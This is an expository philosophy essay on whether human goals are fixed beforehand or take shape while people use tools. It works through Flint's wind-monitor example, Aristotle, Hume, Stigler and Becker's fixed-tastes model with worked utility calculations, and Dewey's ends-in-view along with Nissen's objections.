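# Whether people's goals are fixed in advance or formed while using tools

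## The question and four ways a goal can seem to change

Whether people's goals are fixed in advance or formed while using tools is a question in the philosophy of practical reason, which studies how people work out what to do. People often begin work with some purpose, pick up a tool or build a first version, and end up wanting something other than what they set out to get. On one account, they only discovered through the work what they had wanted from the start. On another, the work made a loose purpose more definite or replaced it with a new one. The answer matters to economics, which has long taken people's preferences as its starting point, to theories that trace value to careful reflection, and to anyone who builds an AI system to act on a person's behalf.

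The engineer Alex Flint gives a hypothetical example in which he is building a wind monitor for paragliders, a device that stands at a flying site and reports over the mobile phone network. High winds knock over the first few prototypes he puts out, so he builds a stronger frame. The phone network then fails for longer stretches than he expected, so he changes the code to wait out the outages. Next he learns that the hobbyists want to know how much the wind speed varies as well as the current speed, so he changes the display. At this point he finds that he wants a hobby project rather than a company built around the product, so he scales the plan down and stops pitching it to funders.

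Flint grants that someone could describe all this as one fixed intention being gradually revealed, but he thinks that description is a stretch. He concludes that an AI system should help people work out their intentions rather than search for finished ones. He gives no cause for the last change. The frame, the network and the display each had a fault to repair, but he mentions none in the plan for a company.

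### Goals, means and tools

A goal, or end, is something a person tries to bring about, such as a working wind monitor, or to live up to, such as honesty towards customers, which is never finished. Richardson (1994), in *Ends in deliberation*, identifies ends by their role in deciding what to do. An end may set the problem that a person deliberates about, or may itself be deliberated about. It is also closely tied to motivation, unlike ordinary beliefs and principles of logic.

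A final end is something a person wants for its own sake, even if it is also a means to something else. For example, a pilot may love flying and also fly to keep fit. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, deals with a narrower class, ultimate ends, which people value solely for their own sake. One end can regulate or override another, at least in some contexts, and Richardson notes that this ranking does not require a single supreme end. A founder who would sell the monitor only if its readings were reliable has put safety above income in that context, but not necessarily above everything else.

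In everyday speech, "means" often refers to tools and resources. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), means are instead actions, choices and intentions, which may involve tools. A tool is any artefact that a person uses in acting, from a pen to a prototype. When someone puts a prototype out on a hillside, the prototype is a tool and putting it there is a means. The distinction matters because anyone who classes tools as means from the start has already partly assumed that tools have no bearing on ends.

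A means can also be part of an end rather than a cause of it. Flicking a switch causes a room to light up, whereas playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still counts as a means. A pianist who has decided on a particular sonata is taking a means to her end when she plays the next measure. If she has decided only to play "something suitable" at a funeral, then settling on that sonata does more than provide a means, because it also settles what her end consists of.

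### Three senses of "fixed in advance"

People who disagree about whether goals are fixed may mean different things by "fixed." One sense is that a goal stays the same over time. Another is that it is fully determinate before the person acts, so that for any two outcomes, the person's goals already determine which is better, or that neither is. A third is that it does not depend on the tool, so that the person would have had the same goal with a pencil as with a prototype.

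Economists have tended to assume several of these at once. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, describes neoclassical economics as assuming that individuals have "stable and context-independent preferences" and using the satisfaction of those preferences as its standard of what is good for people. "Stable" means constant over time. "Context-independent" includes independence of the tool, since the tool a person is using is part of the context. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, assumes determinacy through the axiom of completeness, under which a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* lists completeness among the constraints that people may violate even while trying to satisfy their strongest desires.

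A goal can be fixed in one of the three senses without being fixed in another. A man may want all his life to be a good father without ever having a settled view of how strict a good father is, so his goal is constant but indeterminate. A collector may know exactly which stamps she wants this year and which coins she wants the next, which makes her goals determinate at each moment but not constant. And someone may for decades want brevity whenever he writes by hand and completeness whenever he types, in which case his goals are constant but depend on the tool.

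Flint pitched a company to funders and later did not want one. This shows that his plan changed, but does not by itself show that constancy failed. If he had never had a definite attitude to the choice between a company and a hobby, then determinacy failed, and he had no settled goal on that point that could stay constant or change. If he would have come to the same wish by sitting at a desk with a business plan, then his goal changed over time, but the change did not depend on the prototypes.

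### Four kinds of change

Learning about means is finding a better way to reach a goal that stays the same. The stronger frame and the code that waits for the network are both examples. Flint gives a similar one from his first job after graduate school, where he worked on navigation systems that used video. His team assumed that the camera captured all the pixels of a frame at the same instant. Phone cameras actually capture each row slightly after the one before, and this delay mattered enough that the team had to restate its problem. The team's goal was still working navigation.

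Discovery is finding out about a goal or preference that one already had. Flint and two partners once founded a company to build food-delivery robots. They were not clear at first that they had founded it partly out of a love of robotics, and once they were, they changed some of the ways they pitched and hired. They had found an assumption they were making without knowing it, and Flint does not describe this as overturning it.

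Refinement makes a vague goal more precise in a way the original goal did not settle. Philosophers call it specification. *Specifying ends* (Richardson, 1994) treats it as a relation between two ends or two norms, and as an alternative both to deducing a conclusion from a rule and to reasoning from an end to its means. Specification is possible because the ends people start with need not cover every possible act without exception. A person's other ends affect how they make one end precise, and these ends may conflict. For example, a monitor cheap enough for a club to buy may not be accurate enough to rely on. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, recommends making an end more concrete before trying to act on it. Flint's story raises the possibility that acting on an end also helps make it more concrete.

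Finally, a person acquires a new goal when they come to want something for its own sake that they did not want before, even vaguely. For example, an engineer with no interest in flying might go up once to test a sensor and come to love the sport. This would be a new goal, provided the engineer had no earlier, unnoticed desire to fly. A goal is formed in use if it is refined or newly acquired while a person is using a tool. This excludes goals the person already had and only discovered, even if using the tool led to the discovery.

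The new display is harder to classify than the frame. If Flint's goal was to give paragliders useful wind information, he learned something about means, namely what information they find useful. If his goal was only "to show people the wind", which could mean showing a single number or a measure of gustiness, then choosing to show variability was a refinement, because it made the goal more precise. It is also unclear whether the hobbyists' goals changed. They may have wanted to know the variability for years, or they may have come to want it on seeing a device that gave only the current speed. Flint does not say which.

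### The hobby project

The last step can be read in at least three ways. Flint may have wanted a hobby project all along and taken on a founder's ambitions because people with promising prototypes tend to do that, in which case he discovered a goal he already had. He may have wanted "to do something about wind at flying sites", which neither included a company nor ruled one out, in which case he refined his goal. Or he may have wanted a company and had no wish for a hobby until the days spent building and repairing made him want one for its own sake, in which case he formed a new goal. His wording doesn't settle which reading is right, because he uses "discover" for every step, including the falling frames.

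Flint's behaviour does little to show which kind of change took place, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. In decision theory, an option's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a successful company is worth 30 to Flint, a failed one −10 and a hobby project 5, and the company has a one-half chance of success. The company's expected utility is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × (−10) = 10, which is more than 5, so he pitches to funders. Now suppose the hobby is worth 12, which is more than the company's 10. On the discovery reading, the hobby was always worth 12 to him and he had misjudged it at 5. On the refinement reading, it had no definite worth at first, because any figure from 5 to 12 would have fitted what he cared about, and the work settled it at 12. If the hobby was a new goal, it was worth little to him before and is worth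 12 now.

The same result can occur without any change in these values. Suppose the trouble with the prototypes lowers the chance of success to 0.3. The company's expected value is now 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × (−10) = 2, the hobby is still worth 5, and Flint has only learned that a company was a worse way than he thought to get whatever he wanted from it. His own account, in which he finds that he does not want the company, does not fit this reading very well, but the funders could not tell the difference because the pitches stop in every version.

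Some economists and decision theorists work with "revealed preferences", which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they ascribe to people solely on the basis of actual behaviour. If goals are understood this way, discovery, refinement and a new goal are indistinguishable in this case. The dispute makes sense only if a goal is a fact about a person beyond their behaviour, and other evidence can bear on it, such as what Flint would have answered a year earlier if a friend had asked him whether he wanted to run a company.

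### What each side has to show

If goals are fixed, every apparent change in a goal has to be explained as learning about means or as discovery. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) compares three models that help show how much this requires. Becker's thesis, named after the economist Gary Becker, is that behaviour can be explained in general by assuming that people maximise expected utility relative to fixed and universal tastes. In the first model, classical conditioning, only new information changes preferences. A person who learns A changes her degree of belief in any claim X to P(X | A), the probability she already gave X on the supposition of A, and her preferences among options shift accordingly. Jeffrey conditioning also allows her prior beliefs to change, and generalised conditioning allows her fundamental desires to change as well. A defender of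 fixed goals needs the first two models, which hold fundamental desires constant, to explain every case. A new final end would require generalised conditioning. Refinement is hard to place in any of the models because a vague desire has no single value to change from.

A change counts as learning about means only if an earlier goal and some new information together justify it. It is not enough that the information came before the change. Suppose Flint reads of a fatal crash at one of his sites and loses all pleasure in anything to do with paragliding. The news caused the change, but nothing he wanted earlier, combined with the news, gives him a reason for it. If he had withdrawn the monitor because he had always wanted not to endanger anyone, that goal and the news would together have justified the decision, and the case would count as learning about means.

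The defender also cannot simply appeal to a more general goal whenever a particular one changes. Flint expects this reply. He says that in a later job on autonomous cars, the intentions themselves kept changing. He imagines someone insisting that they all derived from a fixed aim, such as making money or growing the company, and answers that this was not his experience. His memory may be wrong, but the more general goal has to be one that the person really had, and it has to rule something out. "Doing whatever suits me" would cover the company and the hobby equally well, so it could not explain why Flint moved from one to the other.

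The opposing views depend on real cases in which a goal is refined or a new one forms. One such case would refute the claim that all goals are fixed, though it would not show that such cases are common. Discovery is hard to rule out, because failing to notice a goal is poor evidence that it was absent, as the case of the robot company's founders shows. Anyone who says that a goal was formed in use must also show that using the tool, and not just the passage of time, caused the change.

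The idea that preferences could change in this way without new information is at least coherent. *A model of non-informational preference change* represents each option as a point in a space of many dimensions, only some of which matter to the person. Preferences can change when the set of dimensions that matter changes. A company and a hobby differ in income, free evenings and the pleasure of building things. If only income had mattered to Flint, but weeks of work on the prototypes made that pleasure matter too, his preference could reverse even though he had learned nothing new about either option. A defender of fixed goals will answer that the pleasure had mattered to him all along.

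Philosophers have taken four main positions. One is that people bring their goals with them and use tools only as means to achieve them. The American pragmatist John Dewey held that goals form during activity, as expected results that people use to guide their actions and revise as they go. Richardson and others maintain that people can deliberate rationally about their ends as well as their means. Defenders of technological mediation hold that a tool changes how its user perceives, acts and aims, and so redirects the purposes it appears only to serve.

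## The view that goals come first and tools serve them

The oldest of the four positions holds that a person first wants something, then looks for a way to get it, and takes up a tool for that purpose. On this view, using the tool may teach her what works, and even something about herself, but it does not give her the goal. The position fits well with the claim that tools are neutral in value, but does not depend on it.

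### Aristotle and Hume on where ends come from

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor does not ask whether to heal, nor an orator whether to persuade. Each assumes his end and reasons backwards from it. If several means would work, he looks for the easiest and best. If only one would, he asks how to bring that one about, and continues until he reaches something he can do himself, which is where he begins to act. If a step proves impossible, for example because he needs money he cannot get, he gives up the search. The search includes tools, since its subject is "sometimes the instruments, sometimes the use of them".

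Ends come from what Aristotle calls wish. People wish to be healthy, and they choose the acts that will make them so. What a person wishes for depends on his character, because each state of character has its own ideas of what is noble and pleasant. Ends therefore don't come from deliberation, but they can change, since a character can change. The example of the doctor can also be read as applying only while he is treating a patient. He does not ask then whether to heal, but he may once have thought hard about whether to become a doctor.

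How we read Aristotle's remark depends heavily on the word "means", which is W. D. Ross's translation. In another translation of *The Nicomachean Ethics*, choice is concerned with "what brings about ends", and some scholars prefer "what contributes to" ends. A part contributes to a whole, as one measure contributes to a sonata. On that wording, a doctor who works out what health would consist of for a dying patient is still deliberating about what contributes to his end, so Aristotle's remark leaves room for deliberation to refine the end.

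In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that we use reason to find out what causes what, but passion moves us to act. By passion he means desires and aversions as well as strong emotions. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will settle a debt, but the arithmetic would not move him if he did not care about settling it. Hume allows only two ways of calling a desire unreasonable: it may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or it may lead a person to choose means that will not work. In both cases the mistake is in the belief. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it once someone convinces him that it is not. He still likes good flavours, and a defender of fixed goals hopes to explain every apparent change of goal in the same way.

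In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume argues that people must want something for its own sake, because they cannot want each thing for the sake of another without end. He gives the example of a man who exercises because he wants to be healthy, and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, the man can give no reason. He might instead say that he needs his health for his trade, his trade for money and money for pleasure, but he can give no reason for wanting pleasure.

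### The argument from a prior standard

These ideas suggest a short argument that some end always comes before the use of a tool:

1. Choosing a means requires a standard by which it is better than the alternatives.
2. The standard must be in place before the choice.
3. So some end is prior to tool use.

Choosing a tool plausibly requires a standard, but people also pick up tools without choosing them. Aristotle himself says that children and animals act voluntarily without choosing, as do people who act on the spur of the moment. A child who grabs the nearest crayon has not compared it with anything. She may have wanted something, if only to make a mark, but the argument does not show that she did.

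It is less clear that the standard must come before the choice. A writer comparing two drafts of an opening may find, as she reads, that she wants a drier tone, and choose the drier draft. She needs the standard when she chooses, which may be well after she starts comparing. A defender of the goals-first view will answer that she must have brought some standard to the reading, or neither draft would have struck her as better. That is probably right, but that standard may have been only "a good opening", which does not rank the two drafts.

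Even if both premises are true, a goal that comes before one choice of tool need not come before all use of tools. Every choice of a tool may follow some goal without any single goal preceding all the choices, just as every person has a mother who was born earlier, though no mother was born before everyone. Suppose a woman takes up pottery to make dishes for her kitchen and buys a wheel for that purpose. After a year at the wheel, she loves throwing thin-walled bowls for its own sake and buys a finer clay so that she can throw them thinner. Her love of throwing thin bowls came before she chose the clay but after she chose the wheel.

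Hume gives a similar case later in the *Treatise*. He says the pleasure of hunting lies in the movement, the attention and the difficulty. Yet a rich man who enjoys hunting partridges gets no satisfaction from shooting crows, because he thinks crows are useless. The usefulness of the partridges stirs no real passion in him, but it holds his attention, and in the heat of the hunt he comes to care about the birds and is upset when he misses. Hume says more generally that people who pursue something with passion "acquire a concern for the end itself", even if the passion at first came only from the pursuit. He also thinks repetition can lead people to enjoy what they once found harsh. So his claim that ends come from passion and not from reason leaves open whether the passion came before the activity or grew out of it.

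The argument from a prior standard does show that some end came before a person's first chosen use of a tool. That end might be a small child's wish for milk. To show that the potter's goals were fixed in advance, a defender of fixed goals has to add that all her later ends either serve the early ones or were already there unnoticed. The argument doesn't support this further claim, which has to be judged by how well it explains particular cases.

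### Learning to enjoy music

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and that economists should explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. On their theory, people want "commodities" that they produce for themselves out of goods, time and skill, rather than the goods they buy. For example, a person produces music appreciation from a recording, a free evening and a trained ear. Music appreciation has no market price because nobody sells it, but it has a shadow price, which is the person's cost of producing one more unit.

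The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. He treated this as a change in the man. Stigler and Becker keep the man's tastes constant and write his utility as U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. Appreciation depends on the time *t* he spends on music and on his "music capital" *S*, the training and experience that help him to enjoy it:

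M = M(t, S)

More capital makes each hour of listening more productive. A listener's capital depends on his education and on how much appreciation he has produced in the past. Listening therefore builds capital, which lowers the shadow price of appreciation, so he consumes more of it, as he would buy more apples if they became cheaper.

Suppose M = S × t, where M is music appreciation, S is the listener's skill and t is hours of listening, and an hour of his time is worth $12. A novice with S = 1 listens for one hour a week, so a unit of appreciation costs him $12. After a year of listening, S has risen to 3 and a unit costs $4. His response depends on his elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the quantity he wants reacts to the price. With an elasticity of 2, cutting the price to a third multiplies appreciation by 3² = 9, and he now listens for three hours a week. With an elasticity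 of 0.5, appreciation rises only by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, and his listening falls to about 35 minutes a week.

The full model also treats early listening as an investment. The shadow price is the value of the time needed for another unit of appreciation, minus the value of the time that unit will save the listener in later years. Stigler and Becker expect the habit to grow more strongly in the young because old people have fewer years left to benefit. They similarly explain why young people respond more than old people to a lasting change in their surroundings. If an office replaces its typewriters with computers, an older typist may be reluctant to switch because her skills suit the typewriter and she has little time left to benefit from learning new ones, even if she wants the same things as her younger colleagues.

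Survey evidence is consistent with the theory but does not favour it over other explanations. *Demand*, a chapter on the economics of the arts, reports Italian data in which people who take part in musical activities listen to all kinds of music, while non-musicians keep to popular music. Music capital would explain this, but so would a change of taste from playing an instrument, or a tendency of people with wide tastes to take up instruments.

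Whether the listener's tastes stayed the same also depends on whether they are defined over music appreciation or hours of listening. Stigler and Becker point out that their analysis can also be described as music capital raising the marginal utility of time spent on music, which is the utility one more hour adds. Suppose the listener's utility from music is proportional to √M, where M is units of appreciation. This gives an elasticity of 2 if a dollar spent elsewhere is always worth the same to him. His utility as a function of M never changes, but as a function of hours of listening, t, it is proportional to √t when he is a novice and √(3t) a year later. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, but his tastes are constant only in the first.

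### The camera buyer

A goal can also seem to change because a person learns something. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), give the example of someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets until she learns that the left one has won. She now prefers the left ticket, but only because she wanted a winning ticket all along. They call her preference for the left ticket derived and her preference for winning fundamental. The same can happen when she learns a fact about herself.

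Suppose a camera buyer can afford one lens but is unsure what she most likes to photograph. She thinks there is a 0.6 probability that she prefers portraits and a 0.4 probability that she prefers landscapes. A lens that matches her preference is worth 10 to her, and a mismatched one is worth 2. If she buys now, the portrait lens has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and the landscape lens 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, so she buys the portrait lens. If she can first borrow both, and trying them shows her which subject she prefers, she will buy the right lens and get 10. The trial is therefore worth 10 − 6.8 = 3.2 to her. If the trial pointed to the right lens only eight times in ten, her expected value would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, and the trial would be worth 1.6.

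With the fully revealing trial, there is a 0.4 chance that she enters the shop meaning to buy a portrait lens and leaves with a landscape one. The shop assistant would say she had changed her mind about what she wanted. In the model, the value of a match stayed at 10 and that of a mismatch at 2, and only her probability of preferring landscapes changed, rising from 0.4 to 1.

The calculation assumes that she already preferred one kind of picture and that trying the lenses did not change her preference. If she would instead come to love whatever pictures she spent a month taking, either lens bought without a trial would end up matching her preference and be worth 10, so the trial would be worth nothing. The assumption can be tested, for instance by lending some buyers the landscape lens for much longer than others and seeing whether more of them end up preferring landscapes. The assumption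 is close to what the economist Charles Plott calls the discovered preference hypothesis, which is challenged by experiments on preference reversals.

### Redescribing a change as service to a higher goal

On this view, the music lover always wanted appreciation, and the camera buyer always wanted a match. With some ingenuity, one could find such a constant goal behind any change. A writer in Mises Daily complains that Stigler and Becker "define changes in taste out of existence". If every change counts as a new way of serving some higher goal, no observation can count against the view. Flint rejects one such account of his own case, that he wanted to make money all along.

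Defenders can reply that a redescription is justified only if it predicts behaviour, and that some do. "Make money" predicts that a founder will keep pitching as long as the company looks more profitable than the alternatives. If he stops while it still looks more profitable, the redescription is false. Stigler and Becker accept this kind of test, since they say that people should choose between views of taste by which gives more useful results.

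Stigler and Becker suppose that people who follow fashion want social distinction, which requires things that are new in a way others will soon approve. This predicts fashions in goods that other people see and that wear out fairly soon, so in clothes more than in houses, and not in car pistons. Explaining fashion by fickle tastes would not rule out fashions in pistons. Their theory of music capital also predicts that a listener whose hours have grown with experience should cut back sharply if listening becomes more expensive, because his hours would have grown only if his demand was elastic. For heroin, they reverse the mechanism. Each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce. If the user's demand is inelastic, he takes more heroin but gets less euphoria, and a higher price should do little to reduce his use.

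This reply defends particular redescriptions better than it defends the view that all goals are fixed. If Flint's goal was not to make money, someone can propose that it was independence, and then that it was the pleasure of building things. We can test each proposal, but not the claim that some proposal will succeed. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and they even call it trivial, because it tells economists to apply their standard logic as widely as they can. That may be good advice. Strohmaier and Messerli, who think that fundamental preferences do change, agree that it is too easy to explain puzzling behaviour by inventing a change of preference. But advice about how to look for explanations does not prove that no one ever acquires a new goal.

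Assuming that tastes stay constant also creates problems. Strohmaier and Messerli cite Bradley, who argues that the changes of belief needed to preserve fixed tastes may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. They also quote the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who object that the strategy attributes to people beliefs and preferences about far more things than they plausibly have in mind. Strohmaier and Messerli themselves object to the account of heroin because the drug acts on the brain. If preferences are brain states, it would be surprising if heroin changed only the cost of euphoria and never what the user fundamentally wants.

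Predictions can't decide between rival accounts that predict the same behaviour, as they can for Flint's hobby project. A woman who has never heard a string quartet might start going to concerts and, ten years later, be willing to give up a holiday to attend one. In Stigler and Becker's model, she had the same taste for music appreciation at the start but was bad at producing it. Someone else may say she came to want something she hadn't wanted before. A complete record of how she spent her time and money could fit both accounts.

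## Dewey's view that goals take shape within activity

Stigler and Becker explain people's actions by what they want, whereas John Dewey starts with action and uses it to explain how people come to want things. In "The Nature of Aims", a chapter of *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he claims that "ends arise and function within action". An end in this sense, which he calls an end-in-view, is a result that a person foresees and that influences what she decides to do now.

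One of Dewey's examples is a mariner, who steers by the stars without sailing towards them. The harbour he is heading for also helps him steer, and it marks the point where he will have to do something different, though he will not stop acting. Dewey concludes that an end-in-view is "a means in present action", and that it ends deliberation but not activity.

The disputed part of Dewey's claim is that ends arise within action. Everyone can accept that ends function within action. Aristotle's doctor also uses an end this way when he works back from the thought of a healthy patient to what he should do this morning.

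### From activity to aim

Dewey thinks that activity comes before any goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a newborn baby who cries when she is hungry, without knowing that crying will bring food. She has an end-in-view only once she has noticed that food follows and can cry in order to get it. Adults also often act without an end-in-view. Welchman (2010), in *Dewey's moral philosophy*, describes a parent who always puts her daughter to bed at eight. Once the parent believes it is eight, her habit is enough to explain why she acts, without adding a desire.

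People start to think about ends when something blocks an impulse or a habit. Suppose someone walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch and stops. At first she is only uneasy. Then she imagines ways of going on, such as jumping or laying a log across. With each idea in mind, she looks at something, perhaps the width of the ditch or the wood nearby, and what she sees makes both the problem and the solution more definite. She ends up with the specific aim of dragging this log to the narrowest part and walking over.

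Dewey holds that an imagined result becomes an aim only when people study how to bring it about. People who watched birds and wished they could fly had only a fancy, he says, until they studied how a bird heavier than air stays up. Similarly, light without oil lamps remained a dream until Edison studied how such light occurs and looked for the means to produce it. This distinction is partly a choice about how to use the word "aim". Most of us would say that the dreamers already had the goal of lighting their rooms with less trouble, and that Edison found a way to do it.

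Acting on an aim can change it. A doctor whose treatment fails may try another, or she may decide that she has been treating the wrong problem. Dewey regards judgements about what is worth doing as hypotheses, which people test by acting on them and seeing whether they value the results.

Flint's repairs to the wind monitor fit this pattern, but his decision to drop the company may not. Dewey says in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that valuation takes place only "when there is something the matter" (quoted in Eames, 1961, *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*). Either something was troubling Flint that he leaves out, or the pattern does not cover his decision to drop the company, which is the change that is hardest to explain.

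### Shooting and targets

Dewey's main example of how goals arise is throwing and shooting, which involves no clear obstacle. "Men do not shoot because targets exist", he writes. In his account, people first throw and shoot as an instinctive reaction to some situation. They notice the result, and from then on they think of throwing in terms of it. They like the activity more now that it has a point, so they take aim instead of throwing at random. They look for things to aim at, which become targets by being shot at, and eventually they make special targets, which make shooting more interesting.

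Suppose a boy throwing stones into a pond happens to hit a floating branch and spends the afternoon trying to hit it again. The next day he sets up tin cans on a wall to throw at. A defender of fixed goals might say he wanted amusement all along, but that doesn't explain why he chose to throw at targets, since skimming stones or climbing a tree would also have been amusing. A better proposal is that he had always liked mastering something difficult. If so, once he can hit every can, he should lose interest or move further back from the wall. If he happily goes on hitting easy cans for weeks, a love of mastery doesn't explain why.

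Dewey's example of throwing is a guess about history. He gives no evidence that people threw without aiming before they threw at things, and a hungry man who threw stones at birds already had the goal of getting food before he picked a target.

According to Dewey, the view he opposes arose when people followed Aristotle in believing that an acorn grows towards the full-grown oak as its fixed end. They naturally assumed that human action has fixed ends too. Scientists gave up such ends in the seventeenth century, and Dewey thinks moral philosophers should have done the same. This is a fair criticism of anyone who derives human goals from a general theory of nature, since the growth of acorns, which have no desires, tells us little about people, who do. It has little force against Hume or against Stigler and Becker, who don't rely on such a theory.

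### Aims from outside an activity

In *Aims in Education*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), Dewey contrasts aims that belong to an activity with aims that someone sets from outside it. He begins by separating ends from mere results. Wind moves the sand in a desert, but no arrangement of the grains completes an earlier one. When bees gather pollen, build cells and feed their young, each step prepares for the next, and the last completes the process. If bees could foresee this outcome, they would have the main element of an aim. Foresight helps people notice means and obstacles and put their steps in order. It also lets them choose between outcomes, as when someone who knows that stagnant water breeds mosquitoes acts to prevent them.

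Dewey thinks it is nonsense to speak of an aim when a pupil does one exercise after another because the teacher tells her to. The teacher sets the order of her work, so she has little use for foresight. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, he imagines a society that thrusts bows into people's hands and keeps them shooting, generation after generation, at targets they had no part in making. He says some weary archer would soon claim that shooting is unnatural and that targets exist to force people to be active.

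However, an aim can come from outside an activity without anyone imposing it. A girl who enters a workshop already wanting to build a guitar can picture the finished instrument and plan her steps around it. Dewey could say that her aim grew out of an earlier activity, such as playing, but she still had it before she picked up a chisel. His criticism of dictated aims does not apply to hers, so it does not count against the goals-first view.

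### Prizing, appraising and the roast pig

In *Theory of Valuation*, Dewey distinguishes prizing a thing from appraising it. To prize something is to like it or hold it dear, and so tend to pursue it. To appraise it is to judge whether it is worth having, given what getting it takes and what will follow. For example, a woman who loves ice cream keeps getting stomach aches and works out that she cannot digest lactose. She considers giving up ice cream or taking pills, but decides to buy a lactose-free kind. Her appraisal has changed what she pursues, and Dewey thinks appraisal can also change the liking itself.

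Eames complains that Dewey never makes clear how prizing leads to appraising. Dewey writes in one place that enjoyment passes into appraisal "insensibly", and elsewhere that inquiry begins with a felt difficulty. In a late footnote he says that prizing and appraising differ in emphasis rather than in kind, and admits that he had earlier separated them too sharply. If they are separate, it is unclear whether the value the woman now puts on lactose-free ice cream developed from her old liking or replaced it.

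People can appraise any end, because whatever they aim at will have consequences of its own. Dewey speaks of "a temporal continuum of activities" in which each stage is equally end and means. Welchman adapts the mariner example to illustrate this. With a storm ahead, the mariner can head for a very safe port that will delay him badly, head for a less safe port with a shorter delay, or turn back to his home port, where the crew could see their families. Each port is a possible end, and he compares them by their consequences.

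Dewey supports his view with a comic story by the essayist Charles Lamb, in which a boy accidentally burns down his father's house with the pigs inside and finds that roast pork is delicious. People then burn down houses whenever they want some. In the version told in The Harvard Crimson's *Cooked and Roasted* (1922), they soon discover that this is a costly way to get a few pork chops, and they find better methods. Dewey argues that if an end had its value entirely apart from its means, burning the houses would not be absurd, since the people got the roast pork they wanted. Their behaviour looks absurd only when we also consider the houses they lost.

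A defender of fixed goals can also account for the loss of the house. Suppose roast pork is worth 10 to a villager and his house is worth 1,000. If he burns the house to get the pork, he ends up 990 worse off. With an oven that uses firewood worth 1, he ends up 9 better off. The pork is worth 10 to him in both cases. The encyclopedia article *Value and Valuation* describes Dewey as attacking the distinction between means and ends while stressing how good something is all things considered. The story is a good reason to consider everything, including the house, but it does not show that the pork has no value of its own.

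Dewey's example of a man buying a suit is harder to answer in this way. The man usually cares more about cheapness than style, but he needs this suit for job interviews. Suppose that, out of 10, a plain suit scores 9 for cheapness and 3 for style, and a smart one scores 3 and 9. With his usual weights of 0.7 for cheapness and 0.3 for style, the plain suit gets 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2 and the smart one 4.8. If he swaps the weights, the totals are reversed. Dewey thinks the man cannot tell how much weight to give each quality until he sees the actual suits and considers what he needs the suit for.

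His wish for a job explains part of the change. If the smart suit costs $300 more but raises his chance of a job worth $10,000 to him from 0.5 to 0.6, the better odds are worth 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,000 to him, so he should buy it. His goals haven't changed. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he comes to prize style more through deliberating. If he keeps buying stylish clothes for weekends at home, the job no longer explains his choices.

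### Nissen's objections

The philosopher Lowell Nissen argues that Dewey fails to refute the distinction between instrumental value, which a thing has as a means, and intrinsic value, which it has for its own sake. He also denies that Dewey has shown the relation between means and ends to be symmetrical, or that people always prize the means as much as the end. A patient who has a tooth drilled to save it need not prize the drilling. The drilling helps save the tooth, but saving the tooth does not help bring about the drilling.

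On Welchman's reading, Dewey holds that whether something has intrinsic or instrumental value depends on how a person regards it in a particular situation. Someone may value pleasure for its own sake when choosing a meal and, on another day, as a way out of a bad mood. In *Educational Values*, another chapter of *Democracy and Education*, Dewey says that pupils should at some point enjoy arithmetic for its own sake, as they should poetry, or it will be less useful to them as a means. This helps explain how the potter came to love working at her wheel. But the wheel can still be valued in two ways, so Nissen is right that the distinction survives.

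Nissen also objects that Dewey cannot account for "external" means, which do not become part of what they produce. Dewey has a good reply, since he says himself that some means remain external to the result while others become part of it. *John Dewey's View of Situations, Problems, Means and Ends*, a book chapter that applies his ideas to medicine, quotes this passage and gives the example of a painting, which contains the artist's paint but not the patron's grant. Accepting external means also answers Nissen's charge that Dewey comes close to a utopian belief that means necessarily resemble their ends, since money does not resemble a painting. However, the more external means Dewey allows, the fewer cases remain in which means and ends shape each other.

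Nissen's most important criticism on whether goals are fixed is that Dewey confuses a goal with the plan for reaching it. If the walker first intends to jump the ditch and then decides to use a log, her plan has changed but she is still going to the lake. The same confusion may explain why Dewey would not call easier lighting an aim before Edison found out how to produce it.

Dewey's defenders can answer that some goals are too vague to separate from the plan. The philosopher J. E. Tiles, whom the same chapter quotes, says that when an end is vague, people discover "at what, exactly, our activity is aimed" only by working out the means. "Discover" is an awkward word, because a vague end has no exact content to find. Suppose the walker had set out only to have a good afternoon outdoors. At the ditch she starts building a bridge, enjoys it, and forgets about the lake. Her choice of the bridge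 settles what her end consists of, as the pianist's choice of a sonata does. Nissen's charge doesn't apply to her, though it is correct about the walker whose goal was to reach the lake.

### Whether Dewey needs ultimate ends

The walker might also give up on reaching the lake. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the only suitable log is narrow, her balance is poor, and a hungry-looking bear is on the other side. Dewey thinks it is irrational to fix an end before finding out what pursuing it will involve and lead to. But the walker turns back because she does not want to be hurt, and she had that aversion before she reached the ditch. Giving up one end seems to require keeping some other concern, and, as Hume argued, her chain of reasons must end somewhere.

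Dewey replies that judgement stops for the time being at "the brute act of holding something dear". The walker may later appraise what she now holds dear, perhaps because of what happens at the ditch. Welchman also quotes him as saying that an existing trouble cuts deliberation short, since an end is good enough if it removes that trouble. So the walker can decide what to do without a supreme end that justifies all her others.

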